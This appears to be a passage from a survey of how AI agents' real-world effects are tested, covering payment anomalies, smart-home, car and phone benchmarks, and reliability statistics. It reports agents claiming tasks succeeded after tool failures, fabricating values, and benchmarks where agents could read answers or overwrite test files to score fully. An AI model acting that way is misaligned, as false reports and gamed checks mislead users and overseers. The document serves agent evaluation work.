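1. The agent calls `book_flight`. The effect *e₁* is a non-refundable ticket for €900, and the observation is "confirmed".
2. It calls `book_hotel`. The effect *e₂* is a reservation for €700, and the observation is again "confirmed".
3. The total is €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip.
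4. It cancels the hotel, which neutralises *e₂*.
5. Nothing neutralises *e₁*, so the ticket survives.

The customer has paid €900 for a flight on a trip she is no longer taking. Every call did what it was supposed to do, so a check for error messages would pass the run. But the run breaks a rule about the whole task: if an agent abandons a task, none of that task's effects should remain. Trofimov and Novikov call this violation *uncompensated residue*.

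The agent could have avoided this by asking for both prices before booking, or by placing a temporary hold on the flight, if the airline offers one. To test for this, a tester could choose prices that each fit the budget but together exceed it, then check both companies' records. The result is acceptable if the records show either a complete trip within the budget or no bookings.

Residue is one of eight such anomalies:

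| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice, gets no reply and pays again |
| Missing effect | It gets no reply, assumes that the payment worked and completes the order |
| Orphaned compensation | It gets no reply and requests a refund for a payment that may never have happened |
| Uncompensated residue | It abandons a trip but can't return the ticket |
| Premature effect | It sends a job offer before the approval, which is then denied |
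| Contaminated effect | It sends invitations that name a room, and another part of the task cancels the room |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same document |
| Phantom compensation | It withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it |

The first three anomalies all begin with the agent not knowing the outcome of a call, and differ only in what it does next. A tester can therefore cover all three with one fault, a lost reply, and see whether the agent retries, carries on or asks for a refund. The last anomaly is the hardest to check because the supplier's reaction is in records that both the agent and the tester may be unable to read.

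The list gives definitions and examples of the anomalies but doesn't measure how often each one occurs. It also leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city.

### When the agent reports success anyway

An agent that knows the outcome is uncertain can tell the user so, but agents often don't. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

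*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines two related errors. In a *false report*, the agent says that a task succeeded although the tool's response shows that it failed. For example, a user asks the agent to email a new meeting time to all participants, the email tool returns "SMTP server unavailable", and the agent writes that it has sent the message. In *continuing on error*, the agent keeps working as if no error had occurred. In a banking example, a request to change the customer's address times out. The agent changes the rent payment without looking up the address, then says that it has updated both.

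These definitions depend on what the agent had seen. The bank may have changed the address despite the timeout. The agent's final message would then be true, and the run would pass a comparison with the bank's records, but the agent had no grounds for the message. An agent that receives a false confirmation and repeats it to the customer has misled her but has made neither error.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish between misreporting the result of the agent's own action and inventing a fact. When a hotel lookup fails and the agent supplies an address anyway, they label this a factual error because the claim is about the hotel.

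HINTBench tests whether models can find the step where a run went wrong, using 596 recorded runs, most of them synthetic. For errors about the state of the task, which include both kinds above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the step and named the right broad category in 47% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 24%. Newer models may do better. Since a language model inserted most of the errors, the benchmark can't show how often agents make them.

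Besides the customer-service runs described earlier, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which the agent had to record whether it had succeeded. Agents recorded a success in 75.8% of them. This figure is a poor guide to current systems because the models date from 2024 and the sample leaves out agents that always record a success.

The same paper describes an inexpensive way to flag suspicious runs. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen, compared with 0.65 for the best LLM judge on the same measure. The classifier doesn't verify what happened, and someone has to train it on runs whose true outcome is known, so a shop would need access to the records for at least a sample of conversations.

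Agents are more honest when a failure is obvious, as Kaynar and colleagues also found. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), between 10% and 25% of answers after a failed call contained a value that no tool had returned or a made-up excuse for not giving one. The share varied with the agent's instructions, but it depended far more on whether the tool's response clearly signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the instructions to name a failure state for the agent to report made such answers about ten times rarer.

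To judge an agent's report fairly, the tester has to know what evidence the agent had when writing it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) controls that evidence by fixing the failed tool response in advance for each of 100 tasks. It also varies how much pressure the user puts on the agent.

### Failures from public bug reports

Testers who inject faults need to know which ones occur in practice. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected reports from the public issue trackers of agent software and used them to justify 22 types of test. Some of the reported failures would be hard to notice from a chat:

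- A filter on a server for NetBox, a tool for managing network records, silently returned all records instead of the matching ones.
- A flight search described as finding direct flights returned flights with one stop.
- A model server produced malformed data, and the agent software dropped the tool call without an error.
- Two servers offered tools with the same name, and the agent software froze.
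- A popular framework set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever.

The reports show that these failures happened, but not how common they are. Zhou and colleagues reopened and checked every report, and replaced two that described something else. They consider 18 of the 22 failure types directly supported by a report, and the other four supported by related reports or research.

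Some of the tests differ a good deal from the reports they are linked to. The NetBox report involves a filter that returns everything, but its test instead adds a second tool with an attractive name, such as one ending in "_Budget", and checks whether the agent picks it over the tool that is actually cheaper. An agent could pass this test and still be misled by the NetBox server's filter.

The benchmark applies the 22 types to 199 short tasks. Across 21 models, mostly small and open, typing errors and rephrased descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Errors during execution, such as timeouts, lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about tools lowered it by about 40.

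A high score for execution errors doesn't show that an agent handles failed writes safely. After the first tool call, the test returns an error such as "Tool execution timed out". An agent that repeats the correct call gets full marks, and one that gives up gets none. This is reasonable for a weather lookup, but a repeated refund call may be the mistake that LIMBO counts as a duplicate. One model made no second call in 47% of its failed runs and often suggested trying again later, which could be the safer answer after a payment has timed out.

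### What a tester can observe on someone else's service

On the payment company's service, the tester has to work with whatever evidence the company provides.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A read-back | What the service currently lists | Changes that are not visible yet, and effects outside the list |
| A receipt or status lookup | Whether the service executed a particular request | Whether it was the right request |
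| The tester's own log of calls | What the agent sent and what came back | Whether the service did what it reported |
| None of these | Nothing about the effect | Everything after the request left |

A *read-back* is a lookup after the change, for example a list of refunds on the test account. It is the closest substitute for comparing databases, but the lookup is itself an API call and can fail without returning an error. If the service ignores the filter for order 1042, the tester may see a refund that belongs to another order. She can repeat the query without the filter to see whether the filter changes the results, and check the order number on each refund. A list taken before the test helps her separate new refunds from old ones. In LIMBO, searches of sent mail lag by two minutes, so an empty result straight after a test doesn't show that the agent sent no mail.

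A receipt avoids some of this if the service stores it and lets the client request it again. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that stores a receipt together with the change. If the reply is lost, the client's status is "outcome unknown" until it looks up the request by its identifier or safely resends it. But a receipt for a $60 refund doesn't show that the customer was owed $60, so the tester still has to compare the receipt with the task.

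Agents can't easily find out which tools offer this. Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints on 98,291 tools from public MCP servers. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools, and the share was 53% when that publisher was excluded. None of the standard hints indicates how to look up the outcome of an earlier call. A newer, experimental part of MCP gives the agent an identifier for checking on a long-running task, but the agent can't use it if the reply containing it gets lost.

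If the service offers neither, the tester still has her own log. It can show that the agent sent the refund twice or never sent it, but not whether the company paid. Searching the log for repeated calls also misses a wrong refund that the agent sent only once. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines agents that try to recover from failed work and finds that some of the harm comes from deletions and from incorrect writes that aren't repeats. It recommends comparing the state with the task, which again requires a read-back.

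Sometimes a service provides no evidence of a call's effect. One of LIMBO's simulated social networks has no way to list posts, so an agent whose post times out can't find out whether it appeared. The benchmark lets the agent ask a simulated human operator, or finish with a list of actions whose outcome it doesn't know. A tester can also ask the company that runs the service. If the company doesn't answer, she can still check that the agent sent the right request once and told the user that the outcome was uncertain, but she should record the effect as unknown.

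## How are effects on homes, cars and phones checked?

A device's record can disagree with its physical state. For example, a motorised blind may report that it is closed while its fabric is caught on a plant pot. A refund, by contrast, is an entry in a payment company's records, so a tester who can read those records sees most of what matters.

Timing is also harder, because the change itself can take time. An air conditioner set to 25°C takes minutes to cool the room, whereas a web service can be slow to display a change that has already happened. If a user asks for the kitchen light to come on when the dishwasher finishes, nothing visible may happen for an hour. Devices also affect one another. Two air conditioners cool a room faster than one, and a car can't play music and the radio through the same speakers at once.

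Suppose an agent has to cool a living room to 25°C. Each kind of evidence in the table is closer to what the user wanted than the one above it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call returned success | The system accepted the command | The air conditioner never acted on it |
| The air conditioner reports a target of 25°C | It stored the setting | The room is still hot, perhaps because a window is open |
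| Its own sensor reads 25°C | The air around the sensor is cool | The sensor is faulty, or the sofa is in a warmer corner |
| A separate thermometer by the sofa reads 25°C | That part of the room is cool | Something other than the agent may have cooled it |

### A simulated home where time passes

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home where rooms respond gradually to devices. Its 17 types of device follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate and operate. Matter groups a device's capabilities into clusters, each with attributes to read and usually commands to send. An air conditioner, for example, has clusters for power, fan speed and temperature control. SimuHome enforces the order that some commands need, so an agent must switch the air conditioner on before it can change the fan speed.

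Every room has a temperature, a humidity, a light level and a dust level. The simulator advances in ticks of 0.1 seconds. For all but light, it first adds the effects of the devices, then moves the result slightly towards the room's natural level:

*x̃* = *x*[*n*] + Σᵢ Δ*xᵢ*[*n*]

*x*[*n* + 1] = *x̃* + α Δ*t* (*b* − *x̃*)

Here *x*[*n*] is the value at tick *n*, Δ*xᵢ*[*n*] is what device *i* contributes during that tick, *b* is the natural level, Δ*t* is the length of a tick, and α sets how fast the room returns to *b*. Light doesn't build up, so the simulator recalculates it at each tick, adding 500 lux for every lamp at full brightness.

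With the default values of α, a room with its devices off gets halfway back to its natural temperature in about 58 minutes. Humidity takes 69 seconds and dust 7 seconds, much faster than dust would return to a real room. Seo and colleagues describe the equations as a simplified model for evaluating agents. The equations are good enough to test whether an agent understands that a room cools gradually, but not to predict when a particular room will reach 25°C.

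#### Commands that run later

To schedule something, the agent calls `schedule_workflow` with a start time and a list of commands. The simulator confirms that it has registered the schedule but doesn't check whether the commands will work, because the devices may be in a different state by then. If a command later fails, the agent gets no error.

In one task, the user wants the air purifier and the heat pump to start 20 minutes after the washing machine finishes. The machine has 59 minutes left, so the agent has to schedule both devices for 79 minutes from now. The simulator accelerates time to that moment and reads the devices' states. The same test on real appliances would take well over an hour. Another task checks that a dryer is off at 99 minutes and running at 100, so an agent that starts it too early fails.

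The benchmark has 600 episodes, with 50 possible and 50 impossible requests of each of six kinds. A request may be impossible because the device doesn't exist, every relevant device is already at its maximum, or the times contradict each other. For example, a user wants the washing machine and the dishwasher to finish by 5:30 p.m., but one of them needs longer. The agent should notice this and explain it.

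The simulator checks the outcome when a request is feasible and would change something in the home. For an explicit command, each target attribute must match the goal exactly. For a hint such as "It feels too sticky here", the humidity only has to move in the right direction, so a drop too small for anyone to feel would pass. The agent must also have looked up what the room contains, so it can't pass by guessing. An LLM judge grades how the agent handles impossible requests and answers questions about the home. On 70 episodes, the judge's agreement with people was 0.826 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

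Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents, including two based on models they had trained further. The smallest models failed almost every task. The table gives success rates for two models that are now dated: GPT-5.1, the strongest overall, and GPT-4.1, the strongest of those that don't reason at length before replying.

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
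|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Act on a hint | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| Control a named device | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Act at a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| Coordinate several appliances | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

Schedules are difficult partly because the agent doesn't find out about its mistakes. When agents controlled devices directly, more than 40% of their successful episodes included an invalid call that they corrected after reading the error, but schedules return no such error. Seo and colleagues told the agent to review its schedule before and after it ran, but it recovered from at most 18.5% of failures when it had to act after another device finished, and from none when coordinating appliances. The agent recovered in 55–67% of cases when the simulator immediately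 reported failed commands. That is an upper bound, since a real home can't reliably detect every failure.

The check can also come too early. GPT-4.1 scored 44% on hints, lower than the 62% scored by the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 had set lights to fade over two or three seconds, although its instructions asked for immediate changes, and the simulator measured the brightness before the fade finished. Waiting three seconds before checking raised its score to 62%.

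### Leaving the other devices alone

SimuHome checks the final state of only the devices and rooms that matter to the goal, so an agent that cooled the living room and also switched off the freezer could pass. *SMH-Bench* (June 2026), a benchmark by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, also requires every device that the task doesn't target to remain unchanged.

The rule is easy to apply in its simulator, HomeEnv, which stores each device's attributes and updates them after a valid command. In a real home, the tester would have to separate device settings from sensor readings, because cooling the living room also changes the temperature that other sensors in the room report. The agent should not fail the test for that change.

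SMH-Bench checks automations in two parts. Suppose the user wants the hallway and staircase lights to come on at a certain brightness whenever a sensor detects motion in particular rooms.

1. **The trigger.** The agent's rule must fire under the same device states as the reference rule. If the trigger is a time, the scheduled times must match.
2. **The action.** The simulator executes the commands and compares the resulting state with the expected one, including the devices that should not have changed.

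A rule that turns on the right lights but responds to a sensor in the wrong room passes the action check and fails the trigger check. Without separate checks, a tester who set off the correct sensor and saw no light would not know whether the trigger or the action was wrong. Checking the trigger also catches a rule that fires too often, which a tester would miss by setting off the correct sensor and looking at the lights once.

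The benchmark has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. When models had to look up the state of the home through tools, 10 of the 13 did worst on automation, one of seven task categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 94% of simple control tasks but 64% of automations. These lookups may be part of the problem for some models. GPT-5.4 built 65.3% of automations correctly when given a summary of the whole home at the start, but only 49.3% when it had to query the devices itself.

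### Cars: systems that share a cabin

*VehicleWorld* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car's cockpit with 30 modules, 250 API functions and 680 properties. The modules share some resources. Only one of music, radio and spoken directions can use the sound channel at a time, and several functions can change the overall volume. A request to start the radio can therefore affect a module that the user never mentioned.

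After each turn, the evaluation compares the cockpit's state with a reference to check whether the right properties changed, whether the others stayed the same, and whether the changes were correct. It scores the first two checks with F1, which is lower when the agent misses relevant properties or wrongly includes others.

The second F1 score can be nearly perfect even when the agent makes a serious mistake, such as opening a window on the motorway. If 3 of the 680 properties should change and the agent changes those 3 and one other, the score for what should change falls to 0.86, but the score for what should stay the same is still above 0.999, assuming every property counts and F1 has its usual definition. Under SMH-Bench's rule, the extra change would make the run fail.

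Yang and colleagues also had experts judge runs by Qwen2.5 models, then compared two automatic methods with the experts' verdicts. At every model size, comparing states produced fewer errors than checking the agent's actions against rules. This fits what happens with software services, where different calls can produce the same result.

Yang and colleagues then had models read the cockpit's state and write code that edits it, instead of calling functions. Average accuracy across eight models rose from 51.1% to 61.5%, although GPT-4o's hardly changed. Editing the property that records a window as closed is enough to close it in the simulator, but in a car somebody still has to connect that property to a motor, and the glass may not move. The researchers warn that their simulation may differ significantly from real deployments.

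#### Uncertain requests and missing abilities

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether an in-car agent recognises when it can't do something, or can't do it yet. A language model plays the driver, and the agent has 58 tools and 19 policies to follow, such as never having the high beams and fog lights on together. The benchmark's software executes the tools itself, so it can score the calls and introduce disturbances (*Policy as Code*, 2026).

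The original set of 240 tasks has three types:

- **Ordinary tasks (100).** The driver wants to change the destination to Paris by the fastest route. The agent has what it needs.
- **Tasks with something missing (90).** The benchmark removes a tool, one of its parameters or part of its result. If no tool can find routes, the agent should tell the driver so.
- **Ambiguous tasks (50).** The driver names Paris but no route. The agent should look for a stored preference first and ask only if it finds none. It fails if it guesses wrongly or asks an unnecessary question.

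For ordinary and ambiguous tasks, the benchmark compares 31 variables with the expected final state. It also checks the state after every turn, and a wrong action counts as a failure even if the agent later reverses it. A window that opens unexpectedly in a moving car can distract the driver even if the agent then closes it.

When the benchmark has removed something a task needs, it doesn't compare states. The agent passes if it makes no invalid calls, breaks no policy and admits the limitation. The simulated driver, who knows what was removed, judges whether the agent admitted it. An agent could therefore admit that it can't find a route, turn up the cabin fan for no reason, and still pass.

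On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 84% of ordinary tasks, 59% of those with something missing and 58% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 was better at admitting when something was missing (74%) but worse on ambiguous tasks (46%). Most of its persistent failures came from acting before it had enough information. When something was missing, the older GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it had no tool to do. GPT-5 was more likely to leave things out, such as not mentioning that it couldn't make a required weather check.

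*VehicleMemBench* (2026) simulates a car with several users whose preferences change over time, and checks the car's state to see whether the agent applied the right person's current preferences. Models operated the tools well when given the correct preferences, but struggled to store and retrieve them on their own.

#### Deciding before anything moves

Another approach tests only the decision to act. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents 202 scenarios, each with a voice command, the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and the available tools. The same command can require different decisions. If a passenger in a parked car says "Unlock all doors", the agent should ask for confirmation, but at highway speed it should refuse.

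The model receives a written policy and chooses one of seven decisions. The last column has the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest of the five models.

| Decision | When it applies | Scenarios | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | The request is safe, clear, permitted and possible | 41 | 97.6% |
| Refuse | The action is unsafe, or the speaker has no right to it | 57 | 77.2% |
| Clarify | The request is ambiguous | 20 | 95.0% |
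| Require confirmation | The action may be fine but affects safety, access or privacy | 20 | 95.0% |
| Require manual control | The driver should use the car's own controls | 20 | 80.0% |
| Emergency response | Someone is in danger | 16 | 100.0% |
| No tool call | No available tool can do it | 28 | 92.9% |

Separating "refuse" from "no tool call" shows why the agent declined. If the car has no tool for opening its sunroof, leaving it closed doesn't show how well the agent judges safety.

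The most dangerous error is a *false execute*, where the model chooses to act when it should have done something else. The three commercial models each made two or three such errors in the 161 scenarios that called for another decision. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made 22. A low count can be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B made no false executes when it had only general safety advice, because it refused all 41 commands it should have carried out.

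No vehicle function runs in this test. A model that correctly decides to execute "Set the temperature to 72 degrees" could still send the value 27. The scenarios also assume that the car has transcribed the command correctly and identified the speaker. Afroze and colleagues assigned the correct decisions themselves, without independent annotators. They conclude that separate software should check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs.

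#### Answers about a car are easier to check

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes tests of two assistants, one supplied by BMW, that answered questions about the owner's manual and couldn't operate the car. Four testing tools competed to find questions for which the assistants left out a relevant safety warning. For example, a driver asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather, and the answer doesn't mention that weather can obstruct the system.

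An LLM judge compared each answer with the warning in the manual. Exida's questions exposed a missing warning 57% of the time, the highest rate of the four tools. ATLAS won overall because it also found a wider variety of failures. One tool scored lower than a baseline that picked warnings at random.

A missing warning can be dangerous, but the judge needs only the assistant's answer and the manual to check for one, though it can still misread them. If the assistant could switch on cruise control itself, the tester would also need to know whether it did so, at what speed, and how the car responded.

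### Phones: create, read, change and delete

Software can read a phone's settings and apps directly. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, use this to test tools for phone agents. In their system, DroidTool, a language model writes Python functions that work on an app's stored data, so an agent can add a calendar entry in one call instead of tapping through several screens. A second step generates tests for those functions and runs them on an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

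The tester doesn't know in advance what notes or contacts the phone holds, and deleting a real one would be harmful. DroidTool therefore arranges related tools in a sequence in which each step prepares the next:

1. Read the existing notes.
2. Create a note called "Test Note" and keep the identifier that the tool returns.
3. Read the note with that identifier and check its title.
4. Change the note.
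5. Read it again and check the change.
6. Delete it.
7. Read once more and confirm that it is gone.

To check a setting, the test records its original value, changes it, checks the change and then restores the original if the tools allow this. If an early step fails, the system skips the steps that depend on it and doesn't count them as passed.

Sometimes no safe starting state is possible. If there is a tool to delete notes but none to create them, the test would have to delete a note it didn't make. Trying to delete a nonexistent note would be safe, but an error message wouldn't show that the tool can delete a real one. DroidTool marks such a case `fixture_unavailable` and doesn't run it. If every case for a tool has this mark, the tool stays unverified and the agent doesn't get to use it.

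Lee and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods, using 121 proposed tools.

| How the system tested the tools | Tools that passed | Later calls without an execution error |
|---|---|---|
| With mock interfaces, without an emulator | 101 | 74.9% |
| One at a time, on an emulator | 82 | 78.8% |
| In related sequences, on an emulator | 113 | 90.2% |

The last column shows that the tools that passed the sequences also failed less often in use, which suggests that easier tests don't explain why more tools passed. The agents' success on phone tasks differed much less, at 79.2% with the sequences and 78.6% with the mock interfaces, which is within the variation between runs.

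A test that reads an entry back can pass even if the app interprets the entry differently. Android's Clock app, for example, stores an alarm's repeat days as a single number, with one binary digit for each day. If the tool that creates the alarm and the tool that reads it both use the same wrong order for the days, the test passes but the alarm rings on the wrong day. This could easily happen, because one model writes both tools from the same document. Looking at the alarm in the app would reveal the mistake, and Lee and colleagues list such on-screen checks as future work.

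### What simulated devices leave unproved

None of these tests checked an effect on a physical device. The homes and cars are simulated, the phone is emulated, and the voice-command and manual tests score only decisions or text. Seo and colleagues give three reasons for simulating a home: a physical testbed is expensive, rearranging it for many different tests is impractical, and scheduled commands run in real time.

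Simulated devices report their state correctly by design. SimuHome copies the room's temperature into every air conditioner's sensor at each tick, so a stuck sensor or direct sunlight never distorts the reading. Matter's fan controls partly account for the gap between reported and actual state, with one attribute for the speed setting and another for the current speed. But the fan reports both values, and neither would show that its blades had come loose.

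GPT-5.1's 86% on direct commands is therefore evidence that it usually picks the right command for a working device. The score doesn't show how often real devices would carry out the command, how long they would take, what happens when someone presses the wall switch a moment later, or whether the agent would notice a failure. In SimuHome, agents recovered from many mistakes because the simulator sent them an error. A jammed blind that reports itself closed sends no error, so the tester needs evidence from outside the device, such as a reading from a light meter in the room.

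## How far can a single pass or fail be trusted?

A single pass on the kettle test can mislead the shop in two ways. The agent may fail the same test tomorrow, because a language model doesn't respond the same way every time. Running the test repeatedly helps with this problem. The test itself may also be wrong, and since every run would repeat the mistake, someone has to audit the test.

### Two ways to count repeated runs

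Suppose an agent has a probability θ of passing a task, and each run is independent of the others. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ  and  pass^k = θᵏ.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass^k, which τ-bench introduced in 2024, is the chance that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Nobody knows θ, so a tester runs the task *n* times and counts the passes, *c*. She then asks what would happen if she picked *k* of those runs at random. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*, the estimates are

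pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)  and  pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose the agent passes 15 of 20 runs of the kettle test. There are 4,845 ways to pick four of the 20 runs. All four runs failed in 5 of these selections, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/4,845, or about 0.999. All four passed in 1,365 of the 4,845, so pass^4 is 1,365/4,845, or about 0.28. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages these estimates over the tasks.

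Pass@k suits work that someone can check before using it. A programmer can ask for four versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. A shop can't do that with cancellations, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled another order. Pass^k is more useful to the shop, since it estimates the chance that *k* customers with the same request will all get the right result.

A few passes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem. An agent that fails one run in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 12% chance of passing 20.

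### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks, 20 runs each

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li and colleagues apply these measures to ThinkingBox, a test system from Microsoft. Its benchmark has 507 tasks set in five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a digital bank and a consulting firm. The tasks are based on confidential support cases from real companies, rewritten with invented people and records. Li and colleagues don't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work.

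Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one of the hotel tasks. A guest wants a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. Her booking starts with no special requests, and her support ticket is open. The simulated user gives the booking reference and the request details only when the agent asks. At the end, the request must be on the booking, the ticket must be marked as solved with the right reason, and the agent must have told her that the room is subject to availability.

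A run passes only if every check passes. With *m* checks, each scored 0 or 1, the verdict is

*V* = *c₁* × *c₂* × … × *cₘ*.

Every task is checked by comparing the final database with the expected one, and in 30 tasks an LLM judge also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last reply. In the other 477, the reply doesn't affect the result, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. Each task has exactly one acceptable final state. Li and colleagues excluded requests that could reasonably end in more than one way, which are common in real support work.

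#### A fresh service for every run

Restoring the records before each run isn't enough if simultaneous runs share a database, because one agent's unwanted change may cause another agent's run to fail. The runs are then not independent, so θᵏ no longer gives the chance that all of them pass.

ThinkingBox gives each run its own copy of the simulated service:

1. A program called the session proxy starts new server processes and loads the starting records.
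2. The agent calls its permitted tools through the proxy.
3. When the conversation ends, the test software collects the changes from the same servers.
4. The proxy shuts the servers down, even if the run crashed.

The agent never sees the commands that load the records, collect the changes and shut down the servers. This matters because agents can exploit access to the grading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming benchmark that left correct answers in a graphics card's memory, where the code under test could read them. Another benchmark let agents overwrite the test files and so score 100% without solving anything.

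### How much one run reveals

Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run success rate, 66.50%, and a published pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3, the best open-weight model, scored 57.37% on single runs and 17.60% on pass^20.

The two pass^20 figures are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues say they use the simpler estimate (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, which gives a task with 19 passes in 20 runs a score of 0.36 instead of 0. Kimi-K3's 17.60% includes this partial credit. Claude's 47.53% equals the share of tasks it passed all 20 times (241 of 507). By the same strict count, Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks, or 13.4%, so the gap between the models is wider than in the published figures.

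Claude's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks and failed all 20 on another 106. If it had a 66.50% chance of passing each run of every task, it would pass all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰), or less than one task in the benchmark.

The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, roughly indicate how well one run's result predicts the next.

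| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed | Share of passing runs from tasks passed all 20 times | Share of failing runs from tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 78% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 23% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same single-run success rate, but GPT-5.4 had mixed results, passing some runs and failing others, on 334 tasks, compared with 160 for Claude. A single pass by Claude is therefore better evidence that it can do the task reliably. Most of Kimi-K3's passes and most of its failures came from tasks with mixed results. Consistent failures are also easier for a company to manage if it can recognise those requests in advance and send them to a person.

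Tasks with mixed results are useful for training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, using the pass-or-fail verdict as the reward. They left out tasks the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Its single-run success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

#### More runs are not more tasks

Running 507 tasks 20 times each gives less precision than running 10,140 different tasks once. Li and colleagues resample whole tasks, each with all its runs, and get a 95% confidence interval of 62.8% to 70.2% for Claude's single-run rate. Treating every run as independent would give about 65.6% to 67.4%, which is too narrow because another set of 507 tasks could be easier or harder. The one-point difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 is well within the uncertainty of the wider interval.

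An average over tasks can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of the online shop's runs but only 8.3% of the car insurer's.

Repeating a test measures only the variation under one set of conditions. Microsoft reports an overall single-run success rate of 37.91% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Li and colleagues report 32.09%. Over 10,140 runs of the same tasks, chance alone would rarely move the average by more than one or two percentage points, so the model's settings, the tasks or the test software probably differed between the two.

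### Failed runs that looked finished

Among twelve of the models, 79,853 runs failed. In 84.9% of them, the conversation ended normally, with a closing message that asked no question. In 80.9%, the agent had also made at least one call that changes records, so a monitor that checked only for a normal ending and such a call would have accepted about four out of five failed runs. In 67.2%, both conditions held and the last tool response contained no explicit error.

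Li and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. The shares are averages over 14 models.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% | An employee with read-only access asks for write access. The tool refuses because he already has access, and the agent tells him that it has upgraded him. |
| It made the wrong change | 10.3% | It reads that a customer has had two payment extensions, the maximum, and grants a third. |
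| It left the user's request unresolved | 7.0% | It marks a delayed parcel's ticket as solved while the delivery is still unresolved, and ends with the words "In the meantime?" |
| It never made the required change | 2.9% | It finds the ticket for a missing parcel but doesn't put it on hold, as the policy requires. |

The table is a poor guide to how often agents cause damage, because a program puts each run under only the first type that fits, starting with tool errors. A run in which the agent ignored an error and then changed the wrong record counts only as a tool error. The database comparison found unintended extra changes in 43.3% of failed runs, compared with 10.3% in the table, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of models.

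Assigning a failed run to any of the four types also assumes that the agent was at fault, but some of these runs may have failed because of the simulated user, the service or the check.

### Errors by the simulated user

GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer in every ThinkingBox conversation. It is instructed to copy names, numbers and dates exactly, and to write "I don't know" if it can't answer any of the agent's questions. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 of its follow-up messages, from conversations with 15 models, to check whether it followed these instructions.

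Two LLM judges checked each message and labelled it *ungrounded* if it contradicted the user's instructions or the conversation so far, or made an unsupported claim that could change what the agent should do. An invented order number would count, but a harmless remark about being in a hurry would not. When the judges disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to five rounds.

The judges labelled 1,227 messages (6.3%) as ungrounded and couldn't agree on 57. About one conversation in ten contained at least one ungrounded message. Two people then reviewed 120 messages without seeing the judges' labels. Of the 60 the judges called ungrounded, one reviewer confirmed 32 and the other 30. Both agreed with all 60 grounded labels.

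If that sample is typical, only about 3% of all messages were both flagged and truly ungrounded. The judges may also have missed some ungrounded messages. All 60 of the "grounded" labels checked were correct, but the 95% interval still allows for up to 6% of such labels to be wrong, which would be about 1,100 messages, nearly as many as the judges flagged.

The rate varied with the agent, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. The same model simulated the user each time, so the agents' questions may explain the difference. For example, an agent that insists on an order number could lead the simulated user to invent one. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had more failures that started with the simulated user than other agents did. But the human review was too small to confirm the rates for individual agents, and the audit did not measure how many failures the ungrounded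 messages caused.

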